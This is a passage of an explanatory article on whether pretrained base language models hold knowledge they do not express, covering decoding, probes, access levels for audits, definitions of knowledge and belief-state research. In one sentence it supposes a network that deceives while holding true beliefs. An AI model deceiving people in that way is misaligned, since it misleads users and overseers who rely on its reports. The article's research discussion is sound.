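# Implicit knowledge in base language models: whether a pretrained model holds more than it expresses

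## What a base model is and what it would mean for it to know something

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. It has had none of the later training that turns such a network into a chat assistant. Many researchers hold that a base model contains knowledge its answers do not show, such as facts, judgements about grammar and ways of working through a problem. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one gets an answer from the model and what one counts as knowledge.

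### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

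To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The term "predictive distribution" refers to the probabilities of every next token and, through them, of every possible continuation, including those the model would almost never write.

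At each position in the training text, training uses these probabilities to compute a penalty called the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that". Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, to reduce the loss. The loss doesn't depend on which token the model ranked first, so raising the probability of a rare but correct word from 0.001 to 0.01 improves the model even if its best guess stays the same.

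To produce text, a decoding method has to choose each token using the model's probabilities, and this is the first point where what the model writes can differ from what it computes. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it writes "all" every time, and the 0.33 probability of "the" has no effect on the text. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "the" appears about one time in three. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the probabilities of the four words lie between 0.23 and 0.27.

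Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that greedy decoding can also miss the answer the model gives the highest overall probability. Suppose a wrong answer's first token has probability 0.5 and the rest then has probability 0.6, for a total of 0.30, while the right answer's first token has probability 0.4 and the rest then has probability 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Greedy decoding produces the wrong answer because its first token is more probable.

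### Prompts, later training and the inside of the network

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so the prompt has to look like text that an answer would normally follow. Given "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model should make "Charles" a likely next word, and then "Darwin". Zero-shot prompts contain no worked examples, while few-shot prompts include a few before the question. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that its main benefit seems to be showing the model the task and the output format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. This is a hint that examples in a prompt often bring out an ability the model already has.

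Post-training is any later training of a base model. It usually starts with training on instructions paired with good responses, then moves to training on people's preferences between responses, often by reinforcement learning. Post-training can change how readily a model expresses its knowledge, so a result from a post-trained model may not hold for a base model.

In Herrmann and Levinstein's account (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024), the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens and performs further computation on the vector. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the prediction of the next token depends only on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. A probe is a small separate classifier, usually linear, that researchers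 train to predict some property of a sentence, such as whether it is true, using only hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

Researchers often judge a probe, or any other score, by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. AUC does not depend on where the cut-off is set. For example, if a model's logit for YES is always higher than its logit for NO, it answers YES to every statement. The difference between the two logits still has an AUC of 1 if it is larger for every true statement than for any false one.

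For sampled answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance that every sample fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one sample is correct about 63% of the time. In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k by drawing more than k samples per problem, counting the correct ones, and computing the chance that k samples picked at random from that pool would include at least one correct answer.

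*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k as a measure of which problems a model could solve. This is reasonable when a correct guess is unlikely, but on a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing succeeds at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time.

### Four levels of access

To find out whether a model knows something, a researcher can look at its sampled text, its output probabilities, its hidden states, or its behaviour after a little more training.

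Sampling text requires only the ability to send prompts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) defines knowledge at this level. It tests a model on the codes that two biomedical catalogues assign to their terms, and counts a code as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 samples gives it correctly. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is post-trained, although the paper calls it the base model because its experiments start from it. A guess is unlikely to produce the right code, so one success is informative. A failure is less informative, because an answer with a 1% chance per sample would pass this test only about 40% of the time.

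Output probabilities let researchers compare candidate answers directly, even those too unlikely to appear often in sampled text. For example, to test knowledge of English grammar, one can feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" (Hu and Levy, 2023, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*). This method depends on companies giving access to the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models.

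Reading hidden states requires access to the network itself. *MechELK* (2026), a framework for extracting unexpressed knowledge, defines a model as having latent knowledge of a fact if some linear function of the hidden state at some layer scores the true answer above every alternative. Taken literally, this definition is very easy to meet. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so with a handful of candidate answers, some linear function will almost always rank the true one first, and another will rank a false one first. The definition is only a useful test if the function must also work on facts that weren't used to fit it, as Gekhman and colleagues require.

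Finally, one can train the model briefly on some examples and test it on questions the examples do not answer. A sharp improvement suggests elicitation, meaning that the training got the model to show knowledge or skill it already had rather than teaching it something new. For isolated facts, a sharp improvement is fairly strong evidence of elicitation, because examples about one set of people carry no information about the spouses or employers of another. Skills are harder to judge, because the model can learn a general procedure from the examples and apply it to the test questions.

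People who audit AI systems use a coarser scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (which adds a limited view of the inner workings) and white-box access (which includes the weights and the ability to train the model further). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) keeps the three classes but allows some fine-tuning under grey-box access. It argues for giving evaluators log-probabilities because they can use them to estimate performance directly, while sampling gives only a rough picture. The grey-box class is too broad for questions about knowledge because it groups output probabilities with hidden states, and much of the argument about unexpressed knowledge concerns the difference between those two.

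"The model knows X" is an incomplete claim until one says at which level. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, from Oliver's Notes, describes a case where a test scored on outputs and a probe disagree. Both results are correct, because the output lacks the answer but some layer encodes it. Gekhman and colleagues also define knowledge relative to a chosen scoring method, measuring it by how often that method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

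*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines knowledge and expression by what an observer could predict. A model knows whether a statement is valid, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear observer can predict the validity from the hidden state. It expresses the validity to the degree that an observer can predict it from the answer. A network computes its hidden states from the prompt, so an unrestricted observer could ignore the network and solve the problem from the prompt alone. Limiting the observer to a linear readout makes the definition depend on work the model has already done.

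Villuri and colleagues also observe that information can be lost but not added between the last hidden state and the margin, and between the margin and the answer, because each depends only on the one before. We should therefore expect some gap between what any network holds internally and what it expresses, but we need measurements to find out how large the gap is and whether anyone can use it.

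### Three readings of "more than it expresses"

The claim that a model holds more than it expresses can mean that the knowledge is in the model's probabilities but not in its samples. Suppose a base model is given a question and assigns most of its probability to further questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The right answer might have a probability of one in ten thousand and still be more probable than every wrong answer. A hundred samples would probably miss it, but comparing the probabilities of candidate answers would find it. This requires a better readout (the procedure for getting an answer out of a model), but no change to the model.

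The knowledge may instead be in the hidden states but not the output probabilities. In that case, a probe can pick out the right answer even though the model doesn't favour it when candidates are compared directly. Oliver's Notes lists ways this can happen: a later part of the network may suppress a token that an earlier part promoted, the information may never move into the form from which the network computes its output, or post-training may divert the answer. Telling these apart requires intervening on the network. If suppression is the cause, disabling the component responsible should raise the token's probability.

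A third possibility is that the knowledge is in the weights but this prompt does not activate it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The weights evidently contain something about Berlin, and the fact counts as encoded because the model can reproduce it in at least one context. A probe on the hidden states for the second wording might find nothing, because the network may not have retrieved the fact. The model might retrieve it if given another wording, a few examples or a chain of intermediate steps.

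Evidence that a model knows something in one sense of the word is weak evidence that it knows it in the others. If a probe identifies correct answers more accurately than the model's output probabilities do, that is little evidence of what a different prompt would retrieve. And if a model does better when a question is reworded, its hidden states may not have contained the answer under the original wording.

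### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. For example, a person can lose track of a long English sentence and still know English grammar.

How far the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models is disputed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that a network trained to predict what people write is, to some degree, a model of human performance, but that whether it could also be a model of competence depends on contested assumptions about how closely performance reflects competence. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for the networks themselves. When they fail, he writes in a sentence that Hu and Levy quote, "it is their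 competence that is at fault". A person can recover from a slip given more time, but extra time does not help a network with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, because it computes the same distribution every time.

Hu and Levy reply that the distinction between competence and performance still has a natural place in language models. They locate competence in the probabilities a model gives to strings of words, and performance in its answers to prompts. They add that errors often disappear when the prompt includes examples or when the model writes out its reasoning first. Katzir's argument holds for one prompt and one step of computation, but it does not show that a failure on that prompt marks the limit of what the weights can do.

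*XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, treats answers to prompts as performance and probing of hidden states as "a direct measure of competence". It places probabilities between the two, whereas Hu and Levy treat them as the competence itself. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader has to check which one an author means.

The distinction is most useful as a warning about test conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, if an analogy puzzle also requires the model to count letters, failure may show only that the model counts badly. A demand that is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a network. For base models, the most common auxiliary demand is the format of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites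 a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model that cannot reply in the required format may still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. The opposite error is to read human abilities into outputs too easily, and looking deeper into a model makes that error more tempting.

### How much "knowledge" should require

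Researchers disagree about whether a model knows a fact when a probe can recover it from the model's hidden states. Some say recoverable information is enough, while others require the model to use the information reliably, across wordings and in reasoning. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, reports that the field has no agreed practical definition, so the benchmark relies on observing outputs instead.

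Much of the older work counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled in the blank in one sentence about it. Fierro and colleagues compare this test with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. The first is true belief, where believing something includes believing whatever follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. The second is true belief with a justification. The third treats knowledge as a basic notion that can't be analyzed, so a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" contains. The fourth is true belief that comes from aiming at the truth, and the fifth is belief that supports correct and relevant predictions.

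The choice of definition changes the verdict even in an easy case. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, and it also said that platypuses have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Under the first definition, which requires consistency, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the second it does, because it can give a sound step-by-step explanation. It also passes the predictive test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. The first definition seems too strict here, since plenty of people who know what a platypus is would give the same four answers.

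Their survey of 105 respondents, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, found no consensus either. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Most of both groups (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists) endorsed the definition that requires aiming at the truth, which is one of the hardest to test on a network.

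Herrmann and Levinstein ask the narrower question of when a pattern in the hidden states should count as something like a belief. They propose four conditions, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right. Coherence requires that rewording a sentence does not change the decoded belief and that negating the sentence reverses it. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires the model to rely on the pattern as one relies on a belief when it produces its output.

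Their main evidence that accuracy alone is not enough comes from their earlier tests of a published probe on base models. The probe had been trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negated. Its accuracy on a set of common facts was over 80%, but it fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even after some training on negations. The probe had learned a property that correlated with truth in the original data. Many properties do, including being widely believed and being easy to verify online. Requiring coherence does not rule these out either, since a probe that tracks whether most people believe a statement can also give consistent results when the statement is reworded.

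The remaining condition, use, separates information a researcher can extract from information the model works with. Researchers test for use by editing the hidden state so that a true statement has the internal marker of a false one, then checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Even a clear change shows use only in the task tested. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would be useful to a system that deceives as well as to one that informs, so it is hard to say how the edit should change the output without knowing what else the network is doing.

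## Why predicting text can require knowledge the text does not state

A model pretrained only on text may learn more than the text states. The main reason to expect this is that what people write depends on things they leave out, such as who they are, what they know and what has just happened. A model that infers these things will predict the next word better, and training rewards better prediction.

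### The argument from log loss

Over many texts, a predictor gets the lowest average log loss when its probabilities match how often each token follows each context. Those frequencies depend on circumstances the text doesn't mention. For example, two film reviews may both open with a seemingly neutral plot summary, but the one by a disappointed viewer is more likely to complain about the ending. A predictor that picks up small signs of disappointment in the summary can raise the probability of a complaint before the author makes one, so its average loss is lower than that of a predictor that misses them.

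A model can learn to infer a viewer's mood even when the text does not state it, because doing so lowers the loss. For the same reason, it can learn to infer an author's education, the outcome of an experiment that a paper is about to report, and the identity of the murderer in a detective story.

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) describes a well-trained model as performing conditional inference. The prompt is evidence about what kind of process is producing the text, and the output is a prediction of how that process would continue. The model therefore answers like a physicist if the prompt looks like a physics lecture, and like a conspiracy theorist if it looks like a conspiracy forum. A model that gets better at prediction can still write bad answers, because it also gets better at predicting people who give them. janus concludes that no prompt-based test can reliably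 find the upper limit of what a model can do, because another prompt might lead the model to predict a more capable author.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper record what happened in the laboratory, while a model has to predict it. Predicting a person's error also takes more than making it, because the model has to know the person well enough to tell which error is coming. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who correctly guesses the errors of an error-prone character she plays,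 without being error-prone herself.

Several commenters on the essay objected that it describes the training task and not the networks that result. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky partly concedes it when he says that GPT models will obviously fail on large primes. Commenters also disputed the claim that the task is harder than being a human, since people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, and the comparison depends on the level of performance required. But most of the critics accept that log loss keeps rewarding better inference even after a model has matched the abilities of the people who wrote the text, and the argument about unexpressed knowledge requires only this weaker claim. Experiments are needed to determine how much inference a real network learns.

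### Two kinds of author

A small calculation shows how a model can hold a correct answer and usually give a wrong one. Suppose a question has a popular but mistaken answer. Of the authors who write about it, 60% are uninformed and give the mistaken answer 90% of the time. The other 40% are informed and give it 5% of the time. Otherwise both groups answer correctly. A model that predicts these authors perfectly and sees only the bare question gives the mistaken answer a probability of

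0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56.

Now suppose the question appears in a passage with some feature of style, such as a careful citation, that is 20 times as likely to come from an informed author as from an uninformed one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the author is informed rise from 40:60 to 800:60, which is a probability of about 0.93. The probability of the mistaken answer becomes

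0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

The citation contains no information about the question, and the model's weights are the same with or without it. The model therefore held the correct answer even when it gave the mistaken one more than half the time. With greedy decoding, it would always answer wrongly without the citation and correctly with it. Someone who saw only the wrong answers would probably conclude that the model didn't know the correct one.

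Training pushes the model to use the citation. On passages that contain it, a model that ignored it and kept its probability at 0.56 would have an average log loss of about 0.79 on the answer, compared with about 0.35 for a model that used it. The reduction comes entirely from a better guess about the author.

### What examples in a prompt can select

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same reasoning to explain why few-shot prompts work. In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how one item follows another. Short biographies, for instance, usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. An ideal predictor considers every concept and weights each by how probable the prompt makes it:

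P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. (The paper uses an integral, which also covers concepts that vary continuously.) If we replace "concept" with "kind of author", this is the calculation in the example above. A prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" makes it likely that nationalities follow names, so "Marie Curie was" should lead to "Polish". The examples don't mention Curie's nationality, which the model must have learned in training.

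A difficulty is that few-shot prompts are strange texts. Biographies don't normally jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the joins between examples are misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the most probable answer still converges on the right one as the number of examples grows, if the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading joins. For every rival concept θ, the condition is

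Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here θ* is the concept behind the prompt, and KLⱼ measures how differently θ* and θ predict the j-th token of an example. The two terms on the right bound the error from the unusual start of each example and from the separator between examples. Longer examples add terms to the left side, which makes the concept easier to identify. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that θ* was among the concepts in that data.

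To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues trained small ones from scratch, with no post-training, on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts and totalling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples in the prompt. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network used in nearly all current language models) answered 81% of test items correctly. The examples did not help when the training data contained only one concept, when it contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens in random order, or when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data. In this setting, examples helped only by selecting a pattern the network had already learned.

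The experiment also shows that two models can predict text about equally well but differ in how readily a prompt brings out what they learned. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% on the same test, although its loss on held-out text was slightly worse than the transformer's (1.35 against 1.33). In a separate test with a smaller transformer, reordering four examples in the prompt changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, so one prompt is a poor measure of what such a network has learned.

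Large language models only approximate the ideal calculation. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that found them breaking a rule that Bayesian predictors must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. Giving such a predictor one more item drawn from its own forecast may change the forecast, but the average change should be zero. The formula above is best read as a description of what training rewards, not of the procedure a network carries out.

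### Evidence that models infer the author

If training rewards guesses about the author, those guesses should be detectable in the model's hidden states. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author but did not state the author's type. Andreas then trained an LSTM to predict the articles.

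The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the network learned that single articles usually did not. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an author who believed only A, 33% fitted one who believed only B, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author in new articles with 98% accuracy. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average hidden state for articles by A authors, 89% of its output consisted of statements from A. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition, at least in a world with three kinds of author.

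An earlier experiment found something similar in real text. As Andreas recounts, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 hidden units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at an extreme value made the network write positive or negative reviews. The network was a base model, but a reviewer's attitude is easier to infer than what an author knows, because reviews are full of words like "great" and "broken".

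The prompts tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong, bear more directly on what authors know. Andreas reports that about 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The best result came from GPT-3, a base model. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. These differences are what the example of the two kinds of author predicts, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because TruthfulQA counts a refusal to comment as truthful. The professor prompt may have made the answers more cautious as well as more accurate.

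Chess provides a cleaner test, because the players produce the game record themselves and their skill can be measured objectively. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on the written moves of games by weak players, with each model limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. At low temperature, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, better than anyone in their training data. The model trained on players below 1500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in those games.

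Low temperature helps here because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, while the other 60% are spread evenly over six bad ones. A model that matches the players chooses the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results, it does so 73% of the time. The knowledge was already in the model's probabilities, but sampling at a temperature of 1 still produced a bad move most of the time. When people share a mistake, however, a low temperature makes that mistake more likely. In the example of the two kinds of author, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the mistaken answer to the bare question from 0.56 to 0.62.

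Karvonen (2024) studied another transformer trained only on the moves of human games, without player ratings. A linear probe could estimate a player's skill from the hidden states, and adding a vector that corresponded to high skill raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. This is the closest parallel to the informed and uninformed authors. The network estimates the player's skill and plays at that level, and raising the estimate makes it play better moves than it would based on the game so far.

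### Tracking what no token names

An author's type stays fixed through a text, but other hidden circumstances change as it goes on. A predictor then needs a belief state, meaning a probability for each possible hidden situation, which it updates after every token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. Since the researchers knew the process, they could calculate the ideal belief state after any sequence. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, then

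η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting x. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A process from the paper shows why a model needs more than the next-token probabilities to predict later tokens. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1), and an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. Before the first digit, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and they are equally likely again after the observer sees "1" and then "0". But at the start, the next two digits are both 0 with a probability of one in six, while after "10" they can never both be 0. A model that kept only the next-token probabilities would treat the two situations as the same and predict the later digits badly.

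For the main test, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states, whose ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last hidden state to the ideal belief states. The fractal appeared in the map's output and became sharper during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each went with the wrong sequence, every point collapsed to the centre. This makes it unlikely that the fitting alone produced the fractal.

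A second process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token probabilities. No single layer, including the last, fully represented these belief states, but the hidden states of all layers together did. Distances between the network's internal representations closely followed distances between ideal belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The network therefore holds information that its next-token probabilities leave out. It can still use this information to predict later tokens, so the information is expressed in the probabilities of longer continuations.

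These networks dealt with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks use the belief states to make their updates. Later work has moved towards ordinary language models. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its next-token probabilities had roughly the right centre and spread, though the prompt stated neither. Probes identified which of nine centres, from 300 to 700, a list came from, with 87% accuracy at the lowest layer and 99% at the highest. When the centre jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's estimate of the centre moved quickly. Its estimate of the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The hidden variables in this test are real, but lists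 of random numbers are very different from prose.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text that was closer to prose and contained a hidden variable. The base model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its hidden states in one of eight directions at every token. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The text looked fairly ordinary and never named the active direction. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents alone. A linear map from its hidden states identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model's probabilities.

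Most of this success came from recognising how each direction affects word choice. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached 52% on the ring documents. The first transformer's advantage over it seems to come from having learned the order of the ring, since the two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change. This is good evidence that a network trained only on text can track a variable the text never mentions and learn how that variable changes.

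Finding belief states that researchers did not plant is harder, because nobody knows what the right answer looks like. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the base model Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that together behave like a belief state. A group passed the test if its position between several extremes predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and one of these seemed to separate first-person, second-person and third-person text. According to the results table, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although the table's caption mentions one that did. Even if the table is correct, the comparison is weak, because five passes distributed at random among the 16 groups would miss all three random groups about 29% of the time. The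 evidence is preliminary, as Levinson says.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) has the advantage of choosing the variables in advance. It finds that pretrained models track several independently changing features of a context at once, in overlapping parts of the hidden state. Together, these studies provide strong evidence that prediction can produce internal estimates of unstated variables, but much less evidence about whether a large base model estimates what the author of an ordinary web page knows.

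### Recognising a style without being able to write it

If a model infers the circumstances behind a text, it would be useful to set them directly, for example by asking for a news article from 2030. Base models offer no dependable way to specify a text's author, date or type. A user can write a header with a date and a headline, but the model's prediction depends on the whole header. The layout may suggest a blog or a short story, and the absence of an author's name may also be a clue. If most training texts with a named author were academic papers, naming any author may lead to academic prose. The model may therefore have the right information even though no obvious prompt selects only that information.

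Post-training makes a model easier to query, but it also changes the probabilities it assigns to text. When a chat assistant writes a news article dated 2030, it is hard to tell whether the content comes from patterns in the news, from science fiction or from a style that people rated highly.

One way to look for knowledge that a model fails to express is to test a relation in both directions. Bayes' rule connects recognising an author with writing like one:

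P(text | author) = P(author | text) × P(text) / P(author).

Suppose two novelists are equally common in the training data, and the model attributes a passage to the first with 90% probability and to the second with 10%. If the model is consistent, the passage must be nine times as probable after the first novelist's name as after the second's. If it is only twice as probable, the model recognises something about the first novelist's style that it does not use when it writes. The same test works for other pairs of tasks. A good summary should make the original text more probable when the model expands the summary, and translating a passage and then translating it back should give something close to the original.

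This argument fits the definition of elicitation well, because one can sometimes recover the missing knowledge without changing the weights. For instance, one could sample many passages under the novelist's name and keep only those the model attributes to that novelist. If independent readers found the selected passages more convincing, the model must have recognised the style using information that it did not use in its ordinary writing.

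A failed inversion shows that the two sets of probabilities disagree, but not which set is wrong. The model might be overconfident when it names authors, or it might treat a name at the top of the page as a sign that the text is about the novelist rather than by them. Recognising an author can also require much less knowledge than writing like them. An odd spelling may be enough to identify an author, but it gives no information about how that author builds a plot. The mismatch is good evidence of unexpressed knowledge only when the model recognises new texts accurately, and only for knowledge of the features it uses to recognise them.

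### What prediction does not reward

Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people would write, whether or not it is true. In the example of the two kinds of author, the model has learned what each group says, but nothing in the training marks one group as right. The calculation would be the same if the informed authors were a small sect with a shared false belief. janus says that training makes a model realistic rather than correct. Andreas notes that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to give false answers on TruthfulQA with the ordinary prompt, as we would expect if they had become better at predicting common misconceptions. Methods for bringing out knowledge without correct labels also face the difficulty of telling what is true from what people believe.

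Changing the supposed author also has limits. If nobody who wrote about a disease knew its cause, no feature of style will lead the model to an author who states it. The model might still work out the cause by combining facts from different texts, but training rewards this only to the extent that it helps the model predict its training texts.

Using the careful citation reduced log loss by about 0.45 on each passage that contained it, but if such passages make up one in a million, the average reduction over all passages is less than a millionth. A network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by using that capacity for grammar or common facts. It could also learn a shortcut, such as associating careful citations with the correct answer to one particular question, without forming any general estimate of how well informed the author is. On that question, the shortcut gives the same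 probabilities as real inference about the author. On other misconceptions, only the general estimate would help.

Small transformers do take related shortcuts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained them on sequences produced by five hidden processes at once. Tracking every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10 when the processes were independent, which loses nothing. When the processes depended on each other in ways that separate tracking cannot capture, the networks still tracked them separately at first, which made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions only later in training. A network could keep the simpler, less accurate representation if its training stops early or it lacks the room to add dimensions.

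Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, performs only a partial version of Bayesian updating. The ideal update goes through the tokens one at a time, while attention combines evidence from many of them in parallel. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a hidden state has, so a model would have to compress it. Whether a detail survived would depend on how much it helped with prediction, and a fact that matters to a person asking a question may have little effect on the loss.

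## Reading knowledge from the model's probabilities instead of its answers

Comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to candidate answers can reveal knowledge that does not appear in its samples. But the probability of a string depends on its length, wording and how common it is, as well as on whether it is right.

### Scoring fixed answers

For a prompt x and a candidate answer y with ℓ tokens, the total log-probability is

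log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The model does not have to write anything. The researcher feeds in the prompt followed by the candidate and reads off the probability of each of the candidate's tokens.

Each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so the total favours short answers. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised log-probability:

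(1/ℓ) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁).

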